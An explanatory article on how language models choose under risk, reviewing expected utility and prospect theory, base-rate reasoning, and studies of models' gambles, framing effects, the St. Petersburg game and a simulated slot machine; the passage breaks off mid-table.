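# Risk attitudes and base-rate reasoning in language model decisions

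## What is a risk attitude, and when is a risky choice a mistake?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People now ask such models for advice on investments and diagnoses, and also use them as agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of these decisions have uncertain outcomes, so the choice depends on the chooser's attitude to risk as well as on what it wants and what it takes the odds to be. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner out. Both value a meal at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as highly as one at a mediocre place, and both put their chance of getting a table there at 50%. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant while Kate books the mediocre one, and they differ only in their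 risk attitude.

### Expected value and expected utility

Take a gamble that pays $100 with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Someone who plays a thousand times will end up with close to $50 a round. Someone who plays once gets $100 or nothing, and might sensibly prefer $40 in hand. (When players stake their own money there is also ruin to think of, losing so much that one cannot go on playing or recover. The Kelly stake, the share of one's wealth to bet that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, is one answer to it.)

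Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, replaces dollars with utility, a number for how much an outcome is worth to the chooser. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

If a chooser's utility is the square root of the dollar amount, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so $25 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, here $50 − $25 = $25. It is positive for a risk-averse chooser, zero for a risk-neutral one, and negative for a risk-seeking one. If utility were instead the square of the dollar amount, the certainty equivalent would be about $71 and the premium about −$21.

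The square-root curve flattens as it rises, so each further dollar adds less than the one before. Within expected utility theory, that flattening is all that risk aversion about money can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains why some philosophers find this too narrow. One coffee drinker cannot tolerate more than a single cup. Another enjoys every cup as much as the last, but needs a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Both take one cup over a coin flip between none and two, for quite different reasons. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps the reasons apart by adding a function r, which sets how much weight the chance of doing better than the worst outcome receives. If p is the probability of the better of two outcomes:

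REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

If utility equals dollars and r(p) = p², the $100 gamble is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25, the same as under the square root. An experimenter who sees only the $25 cannot tell whether the chooser has square-root utility or squares the probabilities. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured certainty equivalents in language models in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, and they say they did not try to separate the two explanations. But they argue that if a model maximises expected dollars or points, that is strong evidence that it is risk neutral, unless there is some reason for each additional dollar or point to be worth more than the last.

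Caution that comes from the utility curve is not a mistake under expected utility theory, which lets the curve have any shape. But that explanation works less well for small stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110 must also refuse one between losing $1,000 and winning any sum, however large. The second coffee drinker's kind of caution is more contested. Its defenders point to a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No assignment of utilities to the three sums yields both preferences. Critics reply that people who choose this way will make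 plans that they later refuse to carry out, or will turn down free information. Philosophers have not settled the matter, so a positive risk premium does not by itself show that a person or model has made an error.

### How people choose: prospect theory

Expected utility theory says how one ought to choose. Prospect theory describes how people do. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and that they distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put this into formulas. The value function is:

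v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set how fast sensitivity fades. Below 1, the step from $0 to $100 matters more than the step from $900 to $1,000, which favours caution over gains and boldness over losses. The multiplier λ is loss aversion: at λ = 2, a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain (if α and β are the same). A weighting function then turns each probability p into a decision weight:

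w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Losses use a separate parameter, δ, in place of γ. When γ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities. When γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones get too little. The value of a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss is the gain's weight times its value, plus the loss's weight times its (negative) value.

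Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median student had exponents of 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With those numbers, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 13%, and a 95% chance gets only 79%. The formulas give a certainty equivalent of about $37 for the $100 coin flip, close to the students' median of $36. The table shows the students' choices at very low and very high probabilities.

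| Gamble | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | risk-seeking |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | risk-averse |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | risk-averse |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | risk-seeking |

So the same people were cautious or bold depending on the gamble, and calling someone "risk-averse" is not very informative unless you name the setting. Loss aversion shows up in gambles that mix gains with losses. The students wanted a possible win of about $202 to accept a coin flip that might cost them $100.

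A decision weight is also different from a belief. The students saw the true probabilities on the screen, so they knew when a chance was 5%, but they still chose as if it were higher.

### Working out the odds: Bayes' rule

Outside the laboratory nobody displays the probabilities, and the chooser has to infer them. Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability on new evidence. For a disease and a positive test, with the vertical bar read as "given":

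P(disease | positive) = P(positive | disease) × P(disease) / P(positive)

Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has the disease, and that the test detects everyone who has it but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The numerator is 1 × 0.001. The denominator covers everyone who tests positive, ill or healthy, and is 1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999 = 0.05095. The probability that someone who tests positive has the disease is therefore just under 2%. Counting people makes this less surprising. Among 100,000 people, all 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 4,995 of the 99,900 who are healthy. Only 100 of the 5,095 people who test positive are ill, which is about 2%.

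The 1 in 1,000 is the base rate, meaning how common the disease is before any evidence about this patient. Giving it too little weight is called base-rate neglect, and trained people are prone to it. Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, describe an experiment in which Casscells and colleagues gave this problem to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals, and 18% got it right. Mike and Hazzan gave a version about a photo classifier to 98 people taking machine learning courses, and 39% chose the right answer from a list. The most common wrong answer was 95%, which comes from subtracting the false alarm rate from 100% and ignoring how rare the target is.

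### How researchers question a model

In their basic test, Mikaelson and colleagues gave the model a prompt, or input text, offering a choice between a sure number of game tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and asked it to answer A or B. A single answer is weak evidence of the model's preference because its output is partly random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the program draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely candidate; at 1.0, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore kept the temperature at 1.0 and asked each question 50 times, for eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of answers that took the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which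 the curve crosses 50%. Tversky and Kahneman had similarly inferred their students' certainty equivalents from a series of choices rather than asking for them directly.

Testers cannot always hold these settings fixed. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, notes that the temperature a user sets has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. The kind of model also matters. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, while a conversational model is trained mainly to reply directly, though a prompt can ask it to explain its thinking first.

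A model's "risk attitude" here means only the pattern in its choices on such a test. A model is risk-averse if its certainty equivalents tend to lie below the expected values, which doesn't imply that it fears losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, even for people, one school holds that a utility function is only a convenient way to represent preferences and doesn't stand for anything in the mind. With models, there is another reason not to infer more than this, because their training text is full of human choices about money and a cautious answer may be an imitation of what a person would say. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish this mimicry from an attitude of the model's own, if models have such a thing.

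### Preference, belief and execution

Suppose a model turns down a 50% chance of $100 and takes a sure $40. It may have the odds right and favour certainty, which is a preference and need not be an error. Or it may have put the chance of winning at 30%, which would make the gamble worth only $30 on average. Taking the $40 is then the right choice given a wrong estimate. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that independent chance outcomes must soon even out after a streak, leads to mistakes in this way by distorting the estimated probability, as does base-rate neglect. Finally, the model may have made an error of execution, writing that the gamble is worth $50 on average, that it wants the highest average payoff and that the gamble is therefore better, but then answering with the letter of the sure option. The recorded choice is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, since better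 information won't help a model that already has the odds right.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found many execution failures. They had Google's Gemma2 models, which are small and now old, choose among buttons with different, unknown average payoffs. To do well, a player must try enough buttons to find the best one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still chose the button with the best payoffs so far.

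A newer experiment, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure belief and execution separately. The model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small maze drawn in text. The researchers estimated from its internal activity where it believed it was, and inferred from its moves which positions it valued. They then computed how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated belief. Over 3,194 decisions, this gap averaged 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. The estimated belief became vaguer after reasoning, so a more precise belief cannot explain the improvement. In three highlighted cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that the way was blocked. The averages deserve some caution because the inferred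 values predicted only 45% of the model's moves in positions held back for testing, with four directions to choose from.

Stating a gamble's odds leaves less room for false beliefs, but it is still hard to tell whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake in execution. Mikaelson and colleagues examined 13,538 answers in which a model had passed over the option with the higher expected value. All but three of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and the figure was rarely wrong, which mostly rules out miscalculation. But a model that calculates $50 for one option and takes another worth $40 has failed to act on its own conclusion only if its aim was a higher average payoff. An experimenter can set that aim in the prompt, and giving up expected value for safety is then a mistake. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, although Okcu and colleagues, citing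 earlier work, caution that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

A model that acts for someone can pass on all these counts and still choose badly. Suppose Kate's assistant knows her ranking of the restaurants, has the odds right and does exactly what it concludes, but gambles on the fashionable place. Its risk attitude would suit Nate better than Kate. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think about such an assistant. It could be a proxy, which should copy its user's risk attitude, or an off-the-shelf tool, whose attitude the developer sets or tightly limits. A proxy for a reckless user would be reckless too, and the losses may fall on other people. It may also be unclear for whom the assistant is taking the risk, which Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the moral proxy problem. Kate is choosing one dinner, while a company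 that runs the same assistant for a million customers faces the average of a million dinners. That average will lie close to the expected value, so the company has little reason to share her caution.

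## When the odds are stated, do models choose by expected value or as people do?

Whether an assistant suits Kate or the company that runs it depends on how it chooses once it knows the odds. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles. The table shows the version with gains. A second version turned the same sums into losses.

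| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 |

Someone choosing by expected value takes A, A and B when the sums are gains, and B, B and A when they are losses. For the second pair, prospect theory predicts the opposite choices. Most people will take a sure gain of $3,500 but will risk losing $5,000 rather than accept a certain loss of $3,500. Ge and colleagues based the pairs on classic ones from behavioural economics but did not copy them, so that a model could not just recall the published answers.

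Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. The researchers also varied the order of the options and asked for either the letter of the chosen option alone, the letter with a one-sentence explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. This produced 324 questions, and each model answered each question ten times. For each question, the researchers recorded the share of answers that favoured a given option, then correlated these shares with the choices a risk-neutral person would make. A correlation of 1 means that the shares and the risk-neutral choices rise and fall together across the questions, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

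The seven leading models in the study, since overtaken by newer ones, fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the risk-neutral chooser. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues count as conversational, had correlations below 0.5. The split remained after small changes to the opening words of the prompt. The human participants' correlation was only 0.14, probably because people tend to depart from expected value on these gambles. But the conversational models didn't choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human answers most closely, at 0.42.

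The conversational models stand out largely because they are sensitive to how a choice is presented. Swapping the order of the two options often changed their answers, which no risk attitude can explain, but it made almost no difference to the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues were surprised to find that the conversational models were also more sensitive than people to whether the sums were gains or losses. This may be partly because their measure treats a chooser as consistent if the preferred option flips when gains become losses. An expected-value maximiser counts as consistent, but so does someone who takes the sure $3,500 and then gambles to avoid the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts. A model that chooses the sure option both times counts as inconsistent, although ordinary risk aversion would explain its choices.

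### When the model sees past payoffs instead of odds

Ge and colleagues call the difference between choices from stated odds and choices from past payoffs the description–history gap. All seven leading models moved away from expected value and closer to the human answers when they saw past payoffs instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, and the conversational models a long way. People did the opposite, choosing more in line with expected value when they saw past payoffs. The gap was also large in most of the open-weight reasoning models, so reasoning training does not reliably prevent it.

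Psychologists have long known that people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when the odds are stated. People in those experiments often sample the outcomes themselves, whereas these models received a finished list. A model has to estimate the odds from the list, so the gap reflects both its estimates and its attitude to risk. A model that miscounts the $100 payoffs in a list of 20 will appear to have unusual risk preferences. Prompt length probably doesn't explain the gap, because many models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20.

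### Mathematical training, or time to calculate?

Among the open-weight models, Ge and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version trained for mathematics, and the "instruct" versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B with their "thinking" versions. In all three cases, the version trained to reason chose much more like the risk-neutral chooser. The researchers also tested copies of the Olmo models saved after each stage of the later training. With stated odds, the two versions already differed after the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and the next two stages changed little.

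Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key factor. But the two versions also differ in how much they work out before they answer, so the training itself may not be what matters. The requests for explanations don't settle this. Asking for one sentence of explanation brought most conversational models closer to expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of that shift. Ge and colleagues suggest that the request for mathematics may have made these models wordier without improving their reasoning. A simpler possibility is that the models gave the letter first, since the prompt asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, and so chose before they calculated anything. The researchers did not vary the order.

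### Does prospect theory describe the models?

Prospect theory could still describe models that don't choose like the people in this experiment, but with different parameter values. It can even describe a perfect expected-value maximiser, because its formulas reduce to expected value when the exponents, the loss-aversion multiplier λ and the weighting parameter γ are all 1. A good fit is therefore evidence of human-like choice only if the parameters are also close to those fitted to people.

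By that standard, recent models look rather unlike people. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, for stakes of up to £12. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. When the two were equal, most models preferred the sure amount. Prospect theory fitted eight of the nine better than the alternatives, partly because it could account for this preference. But the estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 for Tversky and Kahneman's students and 1.96 in a recent analysis that pooled human studies.

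The human figure is disputed. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) cites pooled estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. The lowest comes from a re-analysis, which Yechiam co-wrote, of only gambles with equal-sized gains and losses. If that estimate is right, people and recent models hardly differ on such gambles.

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how winning or losing each sum would feel. When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. Two of the models also rated all the outcomes together, and these ratings were almost proportional to the money. The ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the sums themselves did. For a developer who wants to know how a model treats losses, its choices are therefore a better guide than its answers about how it would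 feel.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) got much less orderly results in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed to measure people's prospect-theory parameters, and asked about each pair 256 times. The estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 4. Before interpreting the estimates, they required the fitted formula to pass two checks. Its predictions had to be within 20 percentage points of the actual choice rates on average, and it had to score at least 0.10 on a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B failed both checks, and no model scored above 0.225 on the second.

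The checks matter because a fitting program always returns an answer. It tries different parameter values, calculates how often a chooser with those values would take each option, and keeps the values that best match the data. If the model were choosing by the position of the options on the page, the program would still return whichever λ fit best, even though the choices had nothing to do with losses.

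Even a formula that passes can have meaningless parameters. Qwen2.5-7B met both of Wang and colleagues' criteria with a λ of 0.01 and an exponent of 0.43. Taken literally, these values imply that a $100 loss matters as much to the model as a gain of a fifth of a cent. Ge and colleagues ran into a similar problem with GPT-5.1, whose choices a version of prospect theory predicted almost perfectly. The best estimate of its exponent was 0.87, which suggests diminishing sensitivity to money, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.28 to 1.35, which excludes that estimate and suggests increasing sensitivity. With their corresponding probability weights, exponents of 0.87 and 1.33 both rank the three pairs of gambles as expected value does, so GPT-5.1's answers give no basis for choosing between them.

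Ge and colleagues could not measure loss aversion properly either, because none of their gambles mixed a gain with a loss. If every outcome is a loss, doubling the loss-aversion parameter λ has the same effect as making the chooser twice as decisive. For their human participants, two versions of the formula had the same average squared error but gave exponents of 0.04 and 0.87. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

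Wang and colleagues then replaced the stated probabilities with expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful", after working out which probability each model treated as equivalent to each expression. For most models the exponent changed little, but λ and γ shifted considerably. This may be partly because the odds themselves changed, since the researchers had only 14 expressions and had to use the nearest match. Still, a λ that changes with the wording is not a stable trait of the model. Wang and colleagues also kept the models from doing what Ge and colleagues' reasoning models do. They switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, because they wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of human participants.

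### What stories do to the choice

*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) finds more support for prospect theory. Five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and two settings of Claude Sonnet 4, were given stories with three options. In one, a coach with two minutes left in a championship game can choose a certain half point, a 50% chance of one point or a 25% chance of two. When the scores were level, the models chose the certain half point in 89% of answers. When the team was 15 points behind, the options were about stopping the opponent from scoring, and the models chose the 25% chance in 86% of answers.

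Prospect theory predicts this pattern, but it did not appear in other stories. In a story about a change of career, the models chose the safe job in 87% of answers when the text described an industry in decline, but in only 42% when it described an opportunity. In a story about a merger, the framing made almost no difference overall. Payne found no systematic difference between the reasoning models and the others, and concludes that models have picked up human habits of judgement along with human language.

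Payne's experiment and that of Ge and colleagues test different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. All of Payne's options have the same expected value, so a strict expected-value maximiser could choose any of them. His results show what decides the choice when expected values are equal. The models' choices in the championship story also make sense without any special feeling about losses, because half a point is enough for a level team to win but doesn't help a team that is 15 points behind. GPT-4o gives almost exactly this reason in an answer that Payne quotes.

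Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical symbols, with no story. Both models answered nearly every time that they were indifferent. When he made them choose, they took the certain option in every usable answer, the same pattern that Marks and Vollberg found at ties. In the answers that Payne prints, o3 assumes that value is proportional to points, and indifference follows from that assumption. The assumption may therefore explain the disappearance of the framing effect as much as the missing story does.

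Models can still choose by expected value when a gamble is told as a story, if the options differ in expected value. Marks and Vollberg presented some of their gambles as a story about buying shares before a news event. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 still chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions. However, a share price is a more obvious thing to maximise than a career.

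### The St. Petersburg game

A model can also give a human-looking answer for reasons of its own. The St. Petersburg game is a good place to look for this, because people's answers to it are so far from expected value. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first comes up heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is:

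½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so a player who cared only about expected value would pay any price to play, but people offer only a few dollars. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that this is because each additional dollar matters less to the player. If utility is the square root of the prize, for instance, the game's certainty equivalent is only about $5.83.

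Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 named a finite sum, and the median bid was $10. At a temperature of zero, 25 did, and the median bid was $20. On this evidence, the models look about as cautious as people.

The researchers then stopped the game after 20 tosses. A player who still has no heads by then receives $1,048,576, which is 2 multiplied by itself 20 times. Each toss contributes $1 to the expected value, as before. The final prize has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576, so it contributes one more dollar, and the total is $21. Now 26 of the 28 models bid by the expected value at the higher temperature, and 25 did at zero. (Huang and colleagues would have put an infinite bid in the same category.)

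No risk attitude can justify this combination of bids. The shorter game pays the same as the original if heads comes up within 20 tosses, and less if it doesn't, so nobody has a reason to pay more for it. The square-root chooser, for example, values it at a cent less. Yet the median bid for the original game was $10 at the higher temperature, while nearly all the models offered $21 or more for the shorter one, so at least eleven models must have bid more than twice as much for the worse game. A bidder who offers little for the original because they doubt that anyone could pay out billions of dollars should also doubt, if less strongly, that anyone could pay out a million.

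Ignorance of the mathematics does not explain the low bids either. When Huang and colleagues had the models work out the expected value before bidding on the original game, 23 of the 28 still bid a finite amount. Most of the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so a model does not need to reason at length to bid by expected value, at least when the calculation is this easy. However, the researchers had excluded models that could not calculate the game's expected value, so the sample favours models that are good at it.

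Other changes to the game also produced patterns unlike people's. Given $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, 15 models at temperature zero bid the full $100 a play. To win the money back, a player would in practice need a prize of $8,192 or more, and the chance of getting one in 100 plays is about 2.4%. People tend to take more risk when they have more money, but only five models raised their bids moderately when their stated wealth went from $100 to $10,000. Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt helped a little, raising the number of human-like patterns at temperature zero from 13 to 27 out of 112 and leaving 73 in the same category. Huang and colleagues based their idea of a human-like pattern on earlier research and did not give people the same prompts, so these counts are rougher than the result for the shorter game, which doesn't depend on a human comparison.

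### Copying people's choices

Models may bid low in the original game because they copy what people say they would pay, since that game is famous and its 20-toss version is not. Huang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested copying more directly, using two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas, and so on. These choices gave no information about the currencies, because anyone would take the larger sum. The models then chose between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. They took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had "chosen". The effect was about as strong as in a version where people actually preferred one currency and accepted less money to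 get it. In its explanations, GPT-4o inferred a preference for the currency every time.

The models copied less when copying lowered the expected value. In the version with a real preference, 37.5% of the runs followed people's taste when doing so left the expected value unchanged, and 17% did when it halved the expected value. So expected value influenced the models' choices, but it did not fully override the example.

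In another experiment, the models read about an invented study whose participants were either loss-averse or the opposite, and then decided which coin-flip bets to accept. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after it read about loss-averse participants and about 0.93 after it read about the opposite kind. The results were almost the same whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43, although the smaller study is much weaker evidence. Real research had a similar effect on GPT-4o, whose λ was 1.09 when it read nothing beforehand and 1.79 after it read the abstract of the study that estimated human loss aversion at 1.96. Qwen's λ rose only to 1.17.

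Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about bias may be self-fulfilling, in that a model trained on them learns the bias. Their evidence is indirect, because the experiments described the human behaviour in the prompt and did not change the models' training data. The prompt with the abstracts also told the model to answer using only the information provided, which comes close to telling it to imitate the people in the study. The experiments do show that a model's loss aversion can depend on the text in its prompt. An assistant that looks up research on investor psychology before giving advice might therefore become more cautious.

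### Where the disagreements come from

Some of the disagreement reflects the age of the models. In Marks and Vollberg's tests, GPT-4o-mini took the gamble in 54% of the cases where the gamble had the lower expected value, while the newer GPT-5.2 did so in at most 10%. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models with people in a gambling task. The newer models took more risks than people, chose less randomly, and gave gains more weight than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. This fits a wider shift towards risk neutrality in newer models. The models Payne tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, belong to the older generation, as do both models in the copying experiments.

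A model's size affects its choices somewhat differently from its age. Among the open models Ge and colleagues tested, the larger ones made choices that were closer to expected value and also closer to people's choices. Wang and colleagues found that prospect theory tended to describe larger models' choices better, and Bini and colleagues report that larger models have more human-like preferences. Larger models may be less erratic, which would bring their choices closer to any orderly pattern, whether human or risk-neutral.

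Most of the remaining differences in results come from the task. When one option has a higher expected value and they are allowed to calculate, recent models and those trained to reason mostly choose it. Other factors can affect the choice when the expected values are equal, the story sets a goal other than money, or the prompt forbids calculation. This explains how Payne could find reasoning models as susceptible to framing as other models, while Ge and colleagues found them almost unaffected.

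It is still unclear whether mathematical training changes a model's choices directly or only by making it calculate expected values before choosing. Giving one model the same gambles with reasoning on and off would help separate these explanations. Payne did this with Claude Sonnet 4, but only with options of equal expected value, where the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over another.

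## Why do some models keep betting until they have lost everything?

Most of the gambles so far were separate choices, so losing one had no effect on the next. Someone who keeps betting from the same pot of money also risks ruin, which means having too little left to keep playing. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models avoid ruin on a simulated slot machine that wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake. On average, a player gets back 0.3 × $3 = $0.90 for each dollar bet, a 10% loss. The choice with the highest expected value is therefore to leave without betting.

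How quickly a player goes broke depends on the size of the bets. Someone who starts with $100 and bets $10 a round can go broke within ten rounds only by losing all ten, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. This player loses $1 a round on average, so the $100 lasts 100 rounds on average. Someone who bets the whole $100 at once has a 70% chance of going broke in the first round. *Evaluating Model-Free Policy Optimization in Masked-Action Environments via an Exact Blackjack Oracle* (2026) includes a short proof that a player who keeps making the same bet in a losing game is certain to go broke eventually, but that smaller bets make this less likely within a given number of rounds.

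### The slot-machine experiment

Lee and colleagues tested six models. The model started each game with $100 and played until it chose to stop or went bankrupt. In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. The researchers combined these two rules with 32 versions of the prompt, one for each combination of five optional additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the 30% chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 conditions. The table gives the results from the final version of the paper, for NeurIPS 2026, which replace those in earlier drafts.

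| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets | Average loss, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $27 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $52 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $60 |
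| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $17 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its bets, but the models lost their money in different ways. LLaMA-3.1-8B mostly lost its money gradually. It kept betting its winnings, so its bets added up to about $570 a game. With an expected loss of 10% on each bet, it should have lost about $57, close to the $60 it did lose. Gemini-2.5-Flash played fewer rounds when it chose its bets, and 320 of its 769 bankruptcies came from a single large first bet.

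But the comparison favours the $10 bets, because a model betting $10 at a time cannot go bankrupt in fewer than ten rounds, and the average game lasted between two and nine. The low bankruptcy rates in the first column are therefore largely a result of the game's rules. Further experiments are needed to tell whether letting models choose their bets does any harm other than allowing them to bet more.

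### Measuring loss chasing

Gamblers who chase their losses go on betting, often with larger stakes, to win back what they have lost. To look for this and related habits, Lee and colleagues calculated r, the share of its balance that the model bet in each round. They used three indicators:

- *Betting aggression* is the average of r over all rounds, with bets larger than the balance counted as 1.
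- *Loss chasing* is the average relative increase in r from a losing round to the next one, with decreases counted as zero.
- *Extreme betting* is the fraction of rounds in which r is at least one half.

Suppose a model bets $10 of its $100, loses, and then bets $20 of the remaining $90. The share of its balance that it bets has risen from 10% to 22%, a relative increase of 122%. If it had bet $10 again, the share would still have risen to 11% because the balance had shrunk. Since the share can rise without a larger bet, Lee and colleagues treat the indicator as a measure of how exposed the model is after a loss.

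When the models chose their bets, the share rose by an average of 58% after a single loss, compared with 10% when the bets were fixed. It also rose by 28% after a single win. Because decreases count as zero, a model that varied its bets at random would score above zero in both cases, so the indicator doesn't show that a model was trying to win its money back. The models' written reasoning offers some evidence that they were, since five of the six used words about recovering losses more often when they chose their bets. But the researchers did not check this keyword count against human judgement, and in one of the sentences they print as an example of loss chasing, GPT-4.1-mini warns that raising its bets to recover faster could use up its funds.

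### Which freedom leads to ruin?

Lee and colleagues next gave both groups of games the same maximum bet. In one group the model had to bet the maximum every round, and in the other it could bet any amount up to the maximum. Averaged over GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the bankruptcy rate was 7 to 45 percentage points higher with chosen bets at the four maximums tested. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4.1-mini went bankrupt in 2% of games with fixed bets and 56% of games with chosen bets, although its chosen bets averaged only $26.

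Some of this gap arose because models turned down the large fixed bets. GPT-4.1-mini placed a bet in only 64% of the games with a fixed $70 stake. But Gemini-2.5-Flash played every game under both rules at the $70 maximum, and its bankruptcy rate still rose from 20% with fixed bets to 62% when it could choose. It bet less per round when it could choose, but it played about twice as many rounds and staked more in total. When the researchers compared the groups after they had bet the same total amount, chosen bets still led to more bankruptcies, but the gap was smaller, so much of the harm came from playing for longer. After $100 of bets, the gap was 4 to 14 percentage points in the four combinations of model and prompt examined.

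Choosing one's bets involves several freedoms, and a further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B added them one at a time.

| What the model could choose | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
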